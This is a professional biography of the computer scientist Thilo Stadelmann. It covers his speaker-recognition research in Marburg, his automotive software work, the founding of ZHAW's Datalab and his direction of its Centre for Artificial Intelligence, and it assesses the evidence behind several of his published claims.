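# Thilo Stadelmann: a professional biography, from voice recognition research in Marburg to directing ZHAW's Centre for Artificial Intelligence

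## Training in Giessen and Marburg, and the doctoral thesis on voices (2000–2010)

Thilo Stadelmann is a computer scientist who directs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), where he is also professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning. He sits on the board of AlpineAI, which he co-founded, and regularly comments on AI in the Swiss media.

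Stadelmann's own training began at the same type of school, a university of applied sciences (in German *Fachhochschule*, or FH), which centres on practice-oriented teaching and research with industry. According to the CV on his ZHAW staff page, *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat*, he studied computer science with a technical and scientific focus at the Giessen-Friedberg University of Applied Sciences from September 2000 to July 2004. He graduated with a Dipl.-Inform. (FH), a computer science diploma from before Germany's switch to bachelor's and master's degrees, which he and ZHAW equate with an MSc. Universities of applied sciences in Germany did not award doctorates at the time, so he had to move to a university to earn one. In July 2010 he completed a Dr. rer. nat. (*doctor rerum naturalium*, doctor of natural sciences), a research doctorate comparable to a PhD, at Philipps University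 Marburg.

### From the diploma thesis to the Marburg group

Stadelmann submitted his diploma thesis in Giessen, where Peter Kneisel and Oskar Hoffmann examined it, but he wrote it for Professor Bernd Freisleben's group in Marburg. Freisleben gave him the topic, and Ralph Ewerth, a researcher in the group, advised him from day to day. The group was building software for film scholars in a project funded by the German Research Foundation. The software could already find cuts, faces and on-screen text, but nobody had yet dealt with the sound. Stadelmann (2004), in *Sprecherklassifikation in Videos* ("speaker classification in videos"), set out to fill this gap with a program that gives all passages by the same speaker the same label, regardless of who the speakers are, how many there are, or what background noise there is. He knew that this was ambitious. An earlier team that tried it on films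 had reached precision and recall of only about 60%, and had then turned to more promising work.

He stayed on in Marburg as a research assistant in audio and video mining from September 2004 to June 2010. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Voice Modeling Methods for Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2010), he recalled that the prospect of a career in standard software development had not satisfied him, and that a professor from each institution had encouraged him to do a doctorate. He also worked on video, co-authoring the group's entries to TRECVid, an annual evaluation of video retrieval systems, every year from 2005 to 2009, and a 2007 paper on video analysis for psychologists who studied violence in computer games.

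### How a computer recognises a voice

Speaker recognition means working out who is speaking, rather than what the person says. Its tasks vary greatly in difficulty. In *verification*, a caller claims an identity, for instance to a telephone bank, and the program accepts or rejects the claim by comparing the voice with its stored model of that person. In *identification*, the program compares a recording with all its stored models and picks the closest, or decides that none matches. In *clustering*, the program starts without any known speakers. It must sort the recordings by speaker and work out how many speakers there are, as with a film that nobody has indexed.

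The standard method of the time described sound by mel frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short list of numbers for every few milliseconds. Stadelmann's system cut a recording into 20-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame it computed the spectrum, the strength of the sound at each frequency, and added up the energy in 24 bands, narrow at low frequencies and broad at high ones, roughly as the ear does. It then took the logarithm of each band's energy and applied a cosine transform, which rewrites the 24 values as a sum of slow and fast ripples across the spectrum. The system kept 19 of the slower ripples, which give the overall shape of the spectrum and depend on the speaker's mouth and throat. Discarding the others removes most of the information about pitch.

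A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) then records where one speaker's frames tend to fall. It is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p(x) = w₁·N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w₃₂·N(x; μ₃₂, Σ₃₂)

Here x is the list of 19 numbers for one frame, each N is a bell curve in 19 dimensions with its own centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights w add up to 1. To score a whole recording against the model, the program adds up log p(x) over its frames. Reversing or shuffling the frames does not change this sum, so a GMM captures which sounds a speaker makes and how often, but not their order. Stadelmann's main claim as a doctoral student concerned this insensitivity to order.

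### The problem of film speech

A speaker's turn in a film lasts about one second on average, often over music and sound effects. Researchers usually assumed that characterising a voice took 30 to 100 seconds of speech, and the best systems of 2010 still needed seven to ten. People also struggle with such short snippets. Stadelmann cited a test in which listeners who heard only the word "hello" misjudged 26% of voices from their close family and 55% of unfamiliar ones.

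For short utterances, he replaced the single 19-dimensional mixture with a separate small mixture for each coefficient, so there were fewer parameters to estimate from the limited data. To handle noise, he worked with MixMax, a model that represents voice and background separately. He corrected errors in its published equations and argued that it does not suit MFCCs, although other researchers had reported good results with the combination. To compare models quickly, he applied a distance measure from image retrieval directly to their parameters, and he reported a 120-fold gain in speed.

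He also named his method of finding faults in such programs "eidetic design". The designer turns a program's intermediate results, which are large tables of numbers, back into something a person can perceive, such as sound, and listens for what has been lost. The method grew out of an experiment that he and Freisleben had published the year before he finished.

### The listening study of 2009

Stadelmann and Freisleben (2009), in *Unfolding Speaker Clustering Potential*, started from a system's failure to group utterances by speaker. They used TIMIT, a collection of clean studio recordings in which 630 speakers read ten sentences each, and joined each speaker's sentences into one long and one short utterance. The system correctly identified the speakers of all 630 short utterances from models of the long ones. But it misclassified 99.84% of the 1,260 utterances when it had to cluster them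 without prior knowledge of the speakers, even though the researchers had used the right answers to tune the point at which it stopped merging groups. The clustering error was 12.5% with only the first 40 speakers and zero with 20 or fewer.

The system, then was losing information it needed somewhere between the recording and the final grouping. To find out where, they had people do the system's task. They prepared three versions of 14 utterances by seven speakers, four women and three men from one dialect region, so that people could hear the speech at different stages of processing. For the first version, they drew random frames from each GMM and turned them back into sound, which resembled boiling liquid. For the second, they converted the MFCCs back into sound in their original order, which produced a robot voice. The third was the original speech.

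Twenty people took part, mostly students and university staff aged 21 to 64. Each had up to 30 minutes per version to group the utterances that seemed to come from the same speaker. They all heard the strangest version first and the natural one last, so nobody could apply what they had learned from the clear recordings to the others. For comparison, the researchers simulated 10,000 rounds of guessing per version, with the number and sizes of groups similar to those the participants had chosen.

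| What the listeners heard | Mean share misclassified | Same, simulated guessing | Speakers' pairs correctly joined (of 7) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesised models | 0.48 | 0.59 | 3.0 | 23 min |
| Resynthesised features | 0.38 | 0.58 | 3.3 | 17 min |
| Original speech | 0.04 | 0.58 | 6.55 | 9 min |

On these averages, most of the damage happens between the original speech and the features, before any model is involved. Stadelmann and Freisleben nevertheless blamed the models, because of three of the twenty listeners. Two of these grouped the robot voices perfectly, and the third made one wrong connection. These three took about 30 minutes, while the others took about 14. The researchers reasoned that if a patient listener can do it, the features must still contain the information needed to tell the voices apart. Nobody came close on the boiling liquid, where participants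 did hardly better than chance on some measures of the grouping as a whole.

Participants said they had judged the natural voices mostly by timbre and the speaker's apparent sex, and several also named rhythm and speed. The study defined timbre broadly, to include accent and intonation. Timbre in this sense, rhythm and speed all take more than one frame to emerge, and a GMM discards the order of frames. Stadelmann and Freisleben concluded that an account of time was "crucially missing" from voice models. They considered the loss of pitch, a strong cue to a speaker's sex, less serious.

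The experiment is ingenious, but it does not fully support that conclusion. Twenty listeners and seven speakers are a small sample, and the decisive step depends on three people. The sounds were so odd that listeners may have failed as much from unfamiliarity as from missing information. The researchers made this point about the robot voices but did not extend it in the same way to the models. The fixed order of the versions also gave everybody practice before the natural speech. Most awkwardly for the conclusion, the paper reports that the clustering program, with its GMMs, had sorted these same 14 utterances without an error. What a human ear misses in a model is therefore an uncertain guide to what limits a computer, since the program could use information in the models that people could not.

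They tested the idea on a computer by replacing the GMM with a "time model". The model first evened out speaking rate by merging stretched sounds. Then it joined each run of 13 consecutive frames, about 130 milliseconds or one syllable, into one list of numbers. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the outline of one set of examples, learned the region where most of a speaker's lists lie. On the 40-speaker task, misclassification fell from 12.5% to 6.25%, and the share of speech time assigned to the wrong speaker fell from 4.5% to 2.0%. In his thesis, Stadelmann presented this halving as calling into question the field's approach of the past two decades.

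With 80 test utterances, the halving means five mistakes instead of ten. It also doesn't isolate the effect of time order, because the new system also received pitch and used a different kind of model. Adding pitch alone to the old system raised its error to 26.25%, and adding simple measures of change from frame to frame did not help either. But GMMs perform poorly with additional numbers per frame, so these comparisons do not show which change reduced the error. The new system took almost nine hours to do a job that the old one finished in under three minutes.

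### What became of the claim

Stadelmann returned to the question at ZHAW, after neural networks had displaced hand-built features in much of pattern recognition. In *Speaker identification and clustering using convolutional neural networks* (Lukic, Vogt et al., 2016), he and his co-authors dropped MFCCs and GMMs and instead fed a network spectrograms, pictures of sound in which time runs from left to right. They matched the state of the art on TIMIT.

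Two years later he tried a recurrent network, which processes its input in sequence and so can in principle learn how sounds follow one another. *Capturing Suprasegmental Features of a Voice with RNNs for Improved Speaker Clustering* (2018), by Stadelmann, Glinski-Haefeli and colleagues, reported an average misclassification rate of 2.19% on the 40 speakers across four trained networks. By the stricter measure used in the earlier ZHAW papers, the rate was 4.38%, slightly better than their 5%. The researchers' more interesting claim was that the network succeeded because it captured prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Their evidence was indirect. Recurrent networks are built for sequences, and the best results came with segments of about 400 milliseconds, within the range that the 2009 study had considered plausible. The researchers conceded that only listening experiments could confirm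 the claim.

Stadelmann then helped to refute his own explanation. Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023) tested it directly in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2024. They shuffled the columns of the spectrogram, which leaves each frame intact but destroys rhythm and melody. Then they trained and tested four kinds of network, including the recurrent one from 2018, on ordinary and on shuffled speech, with five runs for each condition. A network that relies on temporal patterns should do clearly worse without them.

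On TIMIT, the recurrent network performed about as well or better when the speech frames were shuffled. It misclassified 1.25% of the clustering material in its natural order, and none when it was trained and tested on frames shuffled across the whole utterance. In verification, its equal error rate, the error at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, was 3.53% with natural order and 3.54% with the frames shuffled inside each one-second segment. A convolutional network improved from 6.38% to 5.78% under the same shuffling, and a simpler method that stored only each speaker's average spectrum beat that network on unshuffled speech. One exception was a larger network of the ResNet type, whose error rose from 4.96% to 5.80%. Neururer and colleagues called the behaviour "deep cheating" because the networks rely on the easy cue in single frames and do not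 learn the harder one in the order of the frames.

They also tried to make the networks use other cues by removing the easy one. In one version of TIMIT, they reduced every voice to four broad frequency bands. In another, a speech synthesiser spoke every sentence in the same voice, keeping only the original speaker's timing and loudness. On the synthetic voice, every network had an error of at least 39%, compared with 50% for guessing.

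The paper's title overstates its results, however. On VoxCeleb, a much larger collection with background noise and people talking over one another, order mattered a good deal. The best network had an error of 2.39% on natural speech and at least 2.75 times as much in every condition that involved shuffling. Networks do use the sequence when single frames are not enough, but shuffling cannot show whether they pick up a speaker's personal rhythm or something else that helps to separate a voice from noise.

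The outcome for the 2009 claim is mixed. Based on the listening study, Neururer and colleagues still expected better use of timing to cut errors by a factor of ten. Yet their own results weaken the argument for this forecast. On the 40-speaker task, where the GMM's inability to model frame order had seemed to limit accuracy, a network that never received frames in order made no mistakes. The network had advantages the older system lacked, including training on hundreds of other speakers and more detailed spectral information, and these were evidently enough for clean studio speech without modelling time.

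### Speaker recognition for the police

Low error rates on research collections do not carry over to every recording. Programs trained on adults do worse on children, whose voices differ acoustically, and adapting the programs to children often makes them less accurate on adults. According to the project description for ZHAW's *SAGE* (2026), open-source tools are still not robust enough for police work, and commercial ones are prohibitively expensive and perform no better. The research team is arguing for its own funding here, but the conditions it lists are demanding: poor sound, rapid changes of speaker, and women's and children's voices, which traditional algorithms were not trained on.

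SAGE (Speaker Recognition across Age-Groups for Cantonal Law Enforcement Agencies) began in June 2026 with a budget of 501,460 Swiss francs from DIZH, the digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Stadelmann leads it with Srikanth Madikeri of the University of Zurich, and the team includes Volker Dellwo, Stadelmann's co-author on the shuffling test. According to DIZH's *SAGE* page, the project ends in 2029, and its practice partners are the Zurich Forensic Science Institute and the canton's public prosecutor.

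The cases include telephone fraud in which callers pose as police officers, mostly to elderly people, and investigators are left with dozens of hours of recordings. Children's voices are also evidence in sexual abuse cases. Investigators want to know how many people speak in these recordings and when each one speaks. This is the clustering problem Stadelmann worked on in Marburg, including the difficulties of short segments and noise. The team plans to train voice models that work across ages and sexes, and to deliver a software library and an application that investigators can improve by correcting its results.

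## Automotive software, the move to ZHAW and the Datalab (2010–2021)

In July 2010, the month he completed his doctorate, Stadelmann left university research for TWT GmbH Science & Innovation, an engineering company near Stuttgart. TWT has about 250 specialists and develops engineering concepts and software for the automotive and aerospace industries, according to *TWT GmbH Science & Innovation*, a profile by the European software research programme ITEA. Bachmann's presentation for ITEA, also titled *TWT GmbH Science & Innovation*, lists Mercedes, BMW, Audi and Porsche among TWT's customers.

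Stadelmann started as a software architect and project leader. According to an older copy of his CV at ZHAW, he became head of "smart software" in April 2011 and head of internal IT in April 2012. The same copy lists him as head of smart software until June 2013, five months into his next job. The current CV lists him as a team lead and gives January 2013 as the end of all his work at TWT.

This adds up to two years and seven months. ZHAW Impact (2017), the university's magazine, rounds the period up to three years, as does the Faraday Institute's speaker biography, *Prof Thilo Stadelmann*. On his own website, Stadelmann writes of "several years" in engineering and leadership roles in the automotive industry. The description fits, since he designed software, led projects and a team, and finally took responsibility for a company's IT. Data analysis was part of the job, but none of his titles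 was "data scientist", and his publication list has only one paper from TWT.

### FABELHAFT: inferring distraction from sound

*FABELHAFT* (Stadelmann, Johr and colleagues, 2012) proposed a system that would listen to the inside of a car and work out whether the driver was distracted. The name, German for "fabulous", abbreviates a longer title. The five authors, all from TWT, presented the idea at a conference on driver assistance in Wolfsburg in October 2012. They started from an American figure that attributes a fifth of road accidents to distraction. Several of the most common causes of distraction are audible: conversations and quarrels with passengers, phone calls, loud music and children. Many cars already had a suitable microphone for hands-free calls.

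The first stage came directly from speaker recognition. Engineers would describe the sound by MFCCs and train a Gaussian mixture model for each kind of event, such as "quarrel" or "children demanding attention". The program would then assign new sound to the model that made it most probable. It would have to classify sounds within moments, despite engine and wind noise, so the design used the variant from Stadelmann's thesis with a separate small mixture for each coefficient, which needs over 91% fewer parameters.

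In the second stage, a support vector machine would use the detected events to classify the driver as distracted or not. It could also use the position of the driver's head, estimated from the sound, because a driver talking towards the back seat is not watching the road. If it classified the driver as distracted, the system would lower the thresholds at which the car's braking, distance and lane-keeping assistants intervene. The driver would not have to respond or even notice.

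The authors also wanted cars to share these results with one another, so that a lane-change assistant could urge an attentive driver to take extra care when a distracted one was approaching fast from behind. According to the paper, about 10% of cars would need the technology, delays would have to stay under a second, and drivers would have to remain anonymous.

FABELHAFT was a concept. The paper reports no prototype, no recordings from cars and no measure of accuracy, so the authors' expectation that it would reduce accidents was untested. The second stage looks the hardest, because people can talk without being distracted, and to train the program, researchers must first establish by other means when drivers really are distracted. A false alarm would make the brakes more sensitive for a driver who was paying attention. The authors deliberately left the legal questions and safety standards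 for later.

TWT pursued the subject after Stadelmann left. *Towards Audio-based Distraction Estimation in the Car* (Borchers, Martin and colleagues, 2015) reported early results from a driving simulator. FABELHAFT co-author Viktor Fäßler was also on the team. Six people followed a car that kept changing speed, once undisturbed and once while solving sums such as 22+46 that they heard over headphones. All six reacted more slowly to the car's brake lights while doing sums, but they also tended to leave a bigger gap, and the researchers described their driving as safer overall. The drivers thus partly compensated for their distraction, which complicates the idea that a car should simply intervene sooner. The team had not yet tested whether a program could detect the distraction from sound.

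A year later, a report from the same EU project, *Techniques and Tools for Empirical Analysis Vs2.0* (Larsen, Herout and colleagues, 2016), described a TWT classifier for cognitive distraction as part of a research system for automated overtaking. Stadelmann had no documented role in either piece of work.

### Lecturer and professor in Winterthur

In February 2013 Stadelmann joined ZHAW's Institute of Applied Information Technology (InIT) as senior lecturer in information engineering, which at ZHAW covers databases, search and the analysis of text and large data sets. In June 2015 he became deputy head of this research area and completed a certificate in university teaching. He completed ZHAW's management training in June 2018 and became professor of computer science in July. From 2014 to 2018 he was vice president of SGAICO, the Swiss Group of Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science.

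His research broadened from sound to images and documents. At InIT he led DeepScore, a project on software that reads sheet music, and QualitAI, which used deep learning on images to check the quality of industrial products. Both had funding from the Commission for Technology and Innovation (CTI, now Innosuisse), the federal agency that funded joint research by universities and companies.

The term "data science" helped him describe this mixture. In a profile for the ZHAW magazine, Bhend (2015) quotes him as recalling that the phrase was suddenly there. Until then he had needed long lists to explain his research interests, most of which now fitted under one heading.

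### Seven founders and a laboratory without walls

Seven people founded the ZHAW Data Science Laboratory, or Datalab, in 2013. Five came from InIT and two from the Institute of Data Analysis and Process Design (IDP), where the university's statisticians worked. ZHAW Impact introduced them as follows:

| Founder | Institute | Field | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thilo Stadelmann | InIT | Artificial intelligence, machine learning | Doctorate in computer science, TWT |
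| Gerold Baudinot | InIT (head) | Data warehousing, big data | Management posts at software firms |
| Martin Braschler | InIT | Search technology, language processing | Industry, research stays in the US and Germany |
| Mark Cieliebak | InIT | Automatic text analysis | Doctorate in algorithms, a bank, an IT start-up |
| Kurt Stockinger | InIT | Big data, data warehousing | Research at CERN and Berkeley Lab |
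| Oliver Dürr | IDP | Statistical and deep learning | Doctorate in physics, software for a Basel firm |
| Andreas Ruckstuhl | IDP | Statistics, customer analysis | Doctorate in mathematics, research in Texas and Australia |

Sources agree that the Datalab was founded in 2013 but differ slightly on when. According to his CV, Stadelmann headed it from May, three months after he arrived at ZHAW. In Bhend's account, he moved in spring and had been in Switzerland for barely half a year when the data science trend arrived from the United States. The Datalab came after that, which would put its founding in late summer or autumn. But the founders were due at a conference in Amsterdam on 8 and 9 October with a paper on their experience of setting up the laboratory, so they must have begun some time before. They may have started work in May, with the Datalab taking firm shape in autumn.

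The institutes were already cooperating on individual projects. Stadelmann and his colleagues, according to Bhend, wanted clearer structures and a recognisable profile, so that a company with a data problem would know whom to ask. Dürr also gave a scholarly reason, telling ZHAW Impact that his interests lay on the border between statistics and computer science, where it made more sense to learn from each other than to claim the subject for one side.

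The Datalab is a "virtual organisation" that spans the university's institutes. Under its *Datalab Charter* of February 2016, its members are institutes and centres, and individual researchers are "associates" who belong to one of these. Each member may send at least one representative to the managing board. The board elects a head and a deputy for one-year terms, takes major decisions by simple majority and admits new members. The head represents the laboratory, runs its daily business and has the deciding vote in a tie. Board members have no fixed term as long as they contribute actively. The charter sets the board's size at six to nine, or more if the number of member institutes requires it, but lists ten people for five members, including all seven founders.

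Stadelmann led the Datalab until December 2018 and remains on its board. Leading it gave him influence over its direction and made him its public face. However, its researchers belonged to their own institutes, so the Datalab's headcount does not indicate how many people he managed.

### The founders' case for data science

Stadelmann, Stockinger and colleagues explained in their Amsterdam paper, *Applied Data Science in Europe*, why they thought universities had to reorganise. They described data science as a blend of skills from analytics, engineering and communication, meant to generate value from data. They argued that this made it inherently an applied science, whose result is a "data product", defined as "an exploitable insight derived from collected facts". By this definition, work succeeds when somebody can use its findings, whether or not the method is new.

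The founders argued that companies were asking for data scientists but nobody seemed able to supply them, because the field had grown faster than the curricula. They pointed out that some of the techniques were not new. Physicists, astronomers and biologists had been processing enormous amounts of data for decades, and industry could learn from them. They cited the German retailer Otto, which had analysed its customers' behaviour with neural-network methods that researchers first designed for particle physics at CERN.

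The founders' ideal data scientist is a scientist with entrepreneurial skills who asks the right business questions, understands the techniques and knows the tools. The proposed curriculum covers databases, statistics, machine learning, text analysis, visualisation, privacy, ethics and the design of data products, and students would work on real projects throughout. The founders also stressed that solving complex problems takes people from several disciplines, and that a broad education makes it easier to learn about a new field.

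For universities, this meant departments would have to agree on joint plans for teaching and research. The founders thought this might require "re-thinking established scientific disciplines and organizational structures" and accepting applied topics that fit no department's core subject. They wanted a curriculum that would work across Europe, with accreditation under the Bologna system of comparable degrees. They considered universities of applied sciences ideally placed to start, because most of these universities' research was already done in projects with companies.

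This is a short position paper, and the founders present it as work in progress. It rests largely on their own experience, and they stood to gain if others agreed. They ask, but do not settle, what data science adds to data warehouses (central databases for analysis) and conventional data mining, which companies had long used to answer questions about their customers. They reply that finding out needs more teaching and research, which is candid but weakens the case for reorganising a university around the subject. They are too confident when they suggest, without evidence, that Google often gives better financial advice than a bank's expensive advisers by analysing what people search for.

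The case for cooperation is stronger. Someone who builds a prediction from patients' records needs to know about databases, statistics and the law, and few people know all three. The Datalab took in ZHAW's Center of Social Law early on for this reason. Stadelmann also became more cautious about what the field could achieve. He told Bhend that data scientists must be able to explain what the data do not show, and compared data science to a navigation device that suggests routes while people do the driving.

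### Growth, and the question of results

By late 2015 the Datalab had about 60 researchers from five institutes and centres and had carried out research and development worth about 3 million Swiss francs since its founding. In June 2017, ZHAW Impact reported more than 70 experts and over 35 projects with a total volume of nearly 20 million francs, of which more than 9 million went to ZHAW. In his October slides, *Industrial Applied Data Science @ ZHAW*, Stadelmann (2018) gave about 80 researchers from three departments. The magazine had counted four departments the year before, but its count included two associated partners outside the five member institutes.

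Researchers worked on projects to detect aneurysms, identify people suspected of money laundering, separate false alarms from real ones and reduce food waste. Their partners included the pharmaceutical company Roche, the Swiss accident insurer Suva and many smaller firms.

ZHAW also began continuing education in data science in 2014, and by October 2018 its programme for professionals was full almost to the end of 2019. In March 2014 the Datalab held the first of its national meetings, which Stadelmann's reports on its blog call the Swiss Workshop on Data Science. Attendance rose from 120 that year to 270 in 2017, and to 400 in 2018, after the Datalab had handed the event over to a national network. The event, now called the Swiss Conference on Data Science and AI, is the most visible legacy of his time as head.

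It is harder to establish how much the Datalab helped the companies it worked with. ZHAW and Stadelmann supplied all these figures, which count people, money and attendance. There appears to be no independent evaluation of what the projects achieved. The closest thing to an outside judgement is that the CTI and the Swiss National Science Foundation chose to fund many of the projects, but funders largely assess proposals before the work begins.

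Some of the publicity also makes claims that the evidence does not support. ZHAW Impact wrote in 2017 that the Datalab had found imitators, citing the Swiss Data Science Center of the two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. EPFL's *Switzerland Launches a National Center for Data Science* instead traces the center to an initiative that the governing board of the federal institutes had launched 18 months earlier. The Datalab came first, but that does not show that the center was modelled on it.

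The Datalab has continued to grow since Stadelmann stopped leading it. Robert Vorburger of the School of Life Sciences and Facility Management led the board for a time, according to the ZHAW Datalab's *About* page. By the laboratory's tenth anniversary, Stockinger and Manuel Dömer jointly headed it, and it had 12 institutes and centres from four departments, according to ZHAW (2023).

### The alliance, the book and ZHAW digital

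The Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services, later the data innovation alliance, was the national network that took over the conference. It links universities and companies that want to turn data into products and services. The ZHAW School of Engineering's July 2016 press release, *ZHAW ist Teil der Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services*, presents it as ZHAW's initiative, with ten universities and about 30 companies taking part. In the release, Christoph Heitz of the IDP explained that data scientists extract information and service specialists work out how to earn money with it. The CTI funded the alliance as one of eleven national thematic networks.

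Stadelmann describes himself as a co-founder, one of many. The Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts' *Founding party of the "National Thematic Network data+service"* (2016) also names that university as a founder, and announces the celebration for 31 August with over 40 organisations already in the network. Neuroni, who led an institute at Bern University of Applied Sciences, another founding member, counted only 28 members that November in *General Assembly of the Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services* (2016). The larger numbers may include organisations that had declared an interest but had not yet formally joined.

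His current CV lists him as the alliance's managing director for 2017–2018. The older copy lists the post as "ad interim", from August 2017 to February 2018. Baudinot, his Datalab co-founder and the head of InIT, had been managing director in June 2017. Stadelmann sat on the alliance's board until November 2023.

Braschler, Stadelmann and Stockinger edited *Applied Data Science: Lessons Learned for the Data-Driven Business* (Springer, 2019), which gathers the Datalab's experience. Stadelmann co-wrote seven of its chapters. Four deal with the field as a whole: an introduction and chapters on data science, data scientists and data products. Another covers deep learning in industrial practice, and a sixth covers the use of machine learning and simulation to manage complexity in businesses. The last, written with his fellow editors, draws lessons from the book's case studies. On his website,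 Stadelmann reports more than 123,000 accesses to the book.

In January 2019, right after stepping down as head of the Datalab, Stadelmann became scientific director of ZHAW digital, the university's digitalisation programme. His CV, the only source for this post, does not describe his duties. He held the post alongside his professorship at InIT until March 2021, and the following month he became director of the new Centre for Artificial Intelligence.

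## The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and its research since 2021

ZHAW announced the Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAI) on 31 March 2021 and opened it the next day with a staff of twenty. The centre was a spin-off of InIT, where Stadelmann had worked since 2013. In its press release, ZHAW explained that AI research at the School of Engineering had grown significantly and that a separate centre made it more visible. Stadelmann added that companies looking for a research partner would now find one easily. He and his colleagues had made a similar case for the Datalab eight years earlier. The CAI has its own staff, so its headcount is a better measure of what its director manages than the Datalab's was.

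According to the release, the School of Engineering, under its dean Dirk Wilhelm, launched the centre. The release does not say who first proposed it. The press photo captions call Stadelmann the founder and Mark Cieliebak, who was also one of the Datalab's seven founders, the co-founder. Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency, calls the two men the "initiators".

Stadelmann began as interim head. His CV lists him as director from April 2021, without the word "interim", and by the winter of 2022/23 he was signing the centre's annual report as director. ZHAW's staff profile still listed him as director in July 2026. Stadelmann writes on his website that he also holds the school's chair of "Engineering-Information".

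The centre had 24 staff at the end of 2022 and more than 35 after three new groups started in September 2023. By October 2026 it had over 50 researchers and usually more than 40 master's and doctoral students, according to ZHAW's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. On the same page, ZHAW announces that the centre will become the Institute for AI on 1 January 2027.

### Seven research groups

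The launch release listed four areas of work: autonomous learning systems, explainable AI, natural language processing, and computer vision, perception and cognition. In *Lessons Learned Today for AI of Tomorrow*, a talk for the consultancy PwC that October, Stadelmann (2021) presented the centre's two groups: his own, on computer vision, and Cieliebak's, on language. Five of the present seven groups came later.

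| Research group | Head | Started |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Perception and Cognition | Thilo Stadelmann | 2021 |
| Language AI (earlier Natural Language Processing) | Mark Cieliebak (as of 2021) | 2021 |
| Intelligent Vision Systems | Frank-Peter Schilling | 2022 |
| Explainable AI | Jasmina Bogojeska | 2022 |
| Industrial AI | Alisa Rupenyan | 2023 |
| Responsible AI Innovation | Ricardo Chavarriaga | 2023 |
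| Embodied Mobile Agents | Jorge Peña Queralta | 2025/26 |

Schilling, who is also the centre's deputy director, and Chavarriaga were senior members of Stadelmann's group before they led their own. Chavarriaga's group works on the ethics and governance of AI. Rupenyan came from inspire, a technology transfer partner of ETH Zurich, and works on software that learns to control manufacturing processes. ZHAW's *Three new research groups at the CAI* also introduced Cybernetic Learning Systems, a group under Manuel Renold that the centre no longer lists.

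### Teaching and money

The centre teaches in the bachelor's programmes in computer science and data science, the master's programme in engineering, and continuing education. Stadelmann teaches the two bachelor's modules on artificial intelligence and a master's module on machine learning. In 2022 a bachelor's student began fitting a four-legged robot with image recognition so that later classes could see a neural network act in a room as well as on a screen. ZHAW does not award doctorates, so the centre's doctoral students take their degrees at a partner university. Schilling coordinates one such programme, in data science, with the University of Zurich.

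Most of the documented funding comes from projects. In the preface to the ZHAW Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Readings in AI 2022* (2022), Stadelmann wrote that the centre had "completely re-financed" itself with third-party funds, meaning money from outside the university's basic budget, but he gave no accounts. In a typical project, the researchers work with a company and receive support from Innosuisse, the federal innovation agency. In one such project, worth 1.13 million francs, the centre and ZHAW's applied mathematicians worked with Varian, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, to remove the blur that a patient's movements cause in CT scans. Another used cameras to sort food waste in restaurant kitchens. Slides on the project give an estimated potential saving of 2,500 francs or more per kitchen per month.

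Stadelmann's 2021 slides list completed projects worth more than 8.5 million francs for the language group, which must have carried out many of them at InIT, before the centre existed. The slides also give two values for some projects, such as 800,000 and 420,000 francs for Interscriber, a program that transcribes and summarises conversations, and 910,000 and 480,000 for a system that analyses contracts. The larger figures probably include the partners' shares, in which case the centre received far less than the total.

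Public bodies are partners as well as funders. Stadelmann's group worked with the University Hospital Zurich on video analysis for intensive care. A patient's heart rate may jump when a nurse turns them over, and a monitoring system that cannot detect the movement may raise a false alarm. The planned software would track staff and patient in video too coarse to identify anyone and recognise what they were doing. DIZH, the digitalisation initiative that also funds SAGE, paid for this project and for LINA, a shared site for testing drones and robots. The CAI came up with the idea for LINA, and two researchers from ZHAW's Centre for Aviation led the application.

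Rieter, a Winterthur manufacturer of textile machinery, and the Johann Jacob Rieter Foundation support Rupenyan's professorship with 300,000 francs a year, according to Greater Zurich Area.

### Stadelmann's own group

Stadelmann's group was called Computer Vision, Perception and Cognition when the centre opened and still had that name in the 2022 report. By July 2024 it was called Machine Perception and Cognition. The new name fits the work better, since the group also analyses sound and readings from industrial machines.

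Stadelmann's website lists fifteen people, including himself. Ahmed Abdulkadir, a computer engineer with experience in hospital research, is deputy head, and Hella Bolck, a cancer biologist by training, coordinates complex projects. The others are three doctoral students, a research assistant and eight master's students. The doctoral students, Peng Yan, Pascal Sager and Benjamin Meyer, are doing their degrees jointly with Benjamin Grewe, who has a laboratory at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. Earlier doctoral students took their degrees in Venice, Ulm and Lugano.

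Much of the group's more fundamental research has come out of this arrangement. Sager and Grewe co-authored a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, led by Matteo Saponati, on the patterns that training produces in self-attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to one another. With Meyer, Yan and others, they also published a survey of agents that operate a computer as a person would, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2026.

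### Teaching a computer to read sheet music

Music recognition is the group's longest-running applied subject after voices. Stadelmann led the first project, DeepScore, at InIT, in collaboration with IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano. The aim was a digital music stand for professional musicians. The stand needed a program that could turn an image of a page of sheet music into a file recording which notes to play, and existing programs made too many mistakes.

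Software that reads printed text can mostly work along a line. Music is harder to read because the notation runs in two dimensions. A notehead's height on the stave gives its pitch, and a tiny dot beside it changes the note's length. Some symbols occur hundreds of times on a page and others hardly ever. When the project began, there was also no standard collection of labelled pages for training a network or comparing results.

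The team, which included doctoral student Lukas Tuggener, therefore built one, DeepScores, from computer-generated pages. A program that draws a page can also record the position of every symbol, so nobody has to mark them by hand. The team then trained a convolutional network, which searches for the same visual patterns all over an image. For each point on the page, the network estimates how close the centre of a symbol is, and the symbol's type and size.

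The results are in mean average precision (mAP). For each kind of symbol, the evaluators rank the network's detections from most to least confident and check how many are right as they go down the list. The score ranges from 0 to 100% and falls with false detections and missed symbols. The mAP is the average of these scores over all kinds of symbol, so a rare ornament counts as much as an ordinary notehead. It is not the share of symbols the program reads correctly.

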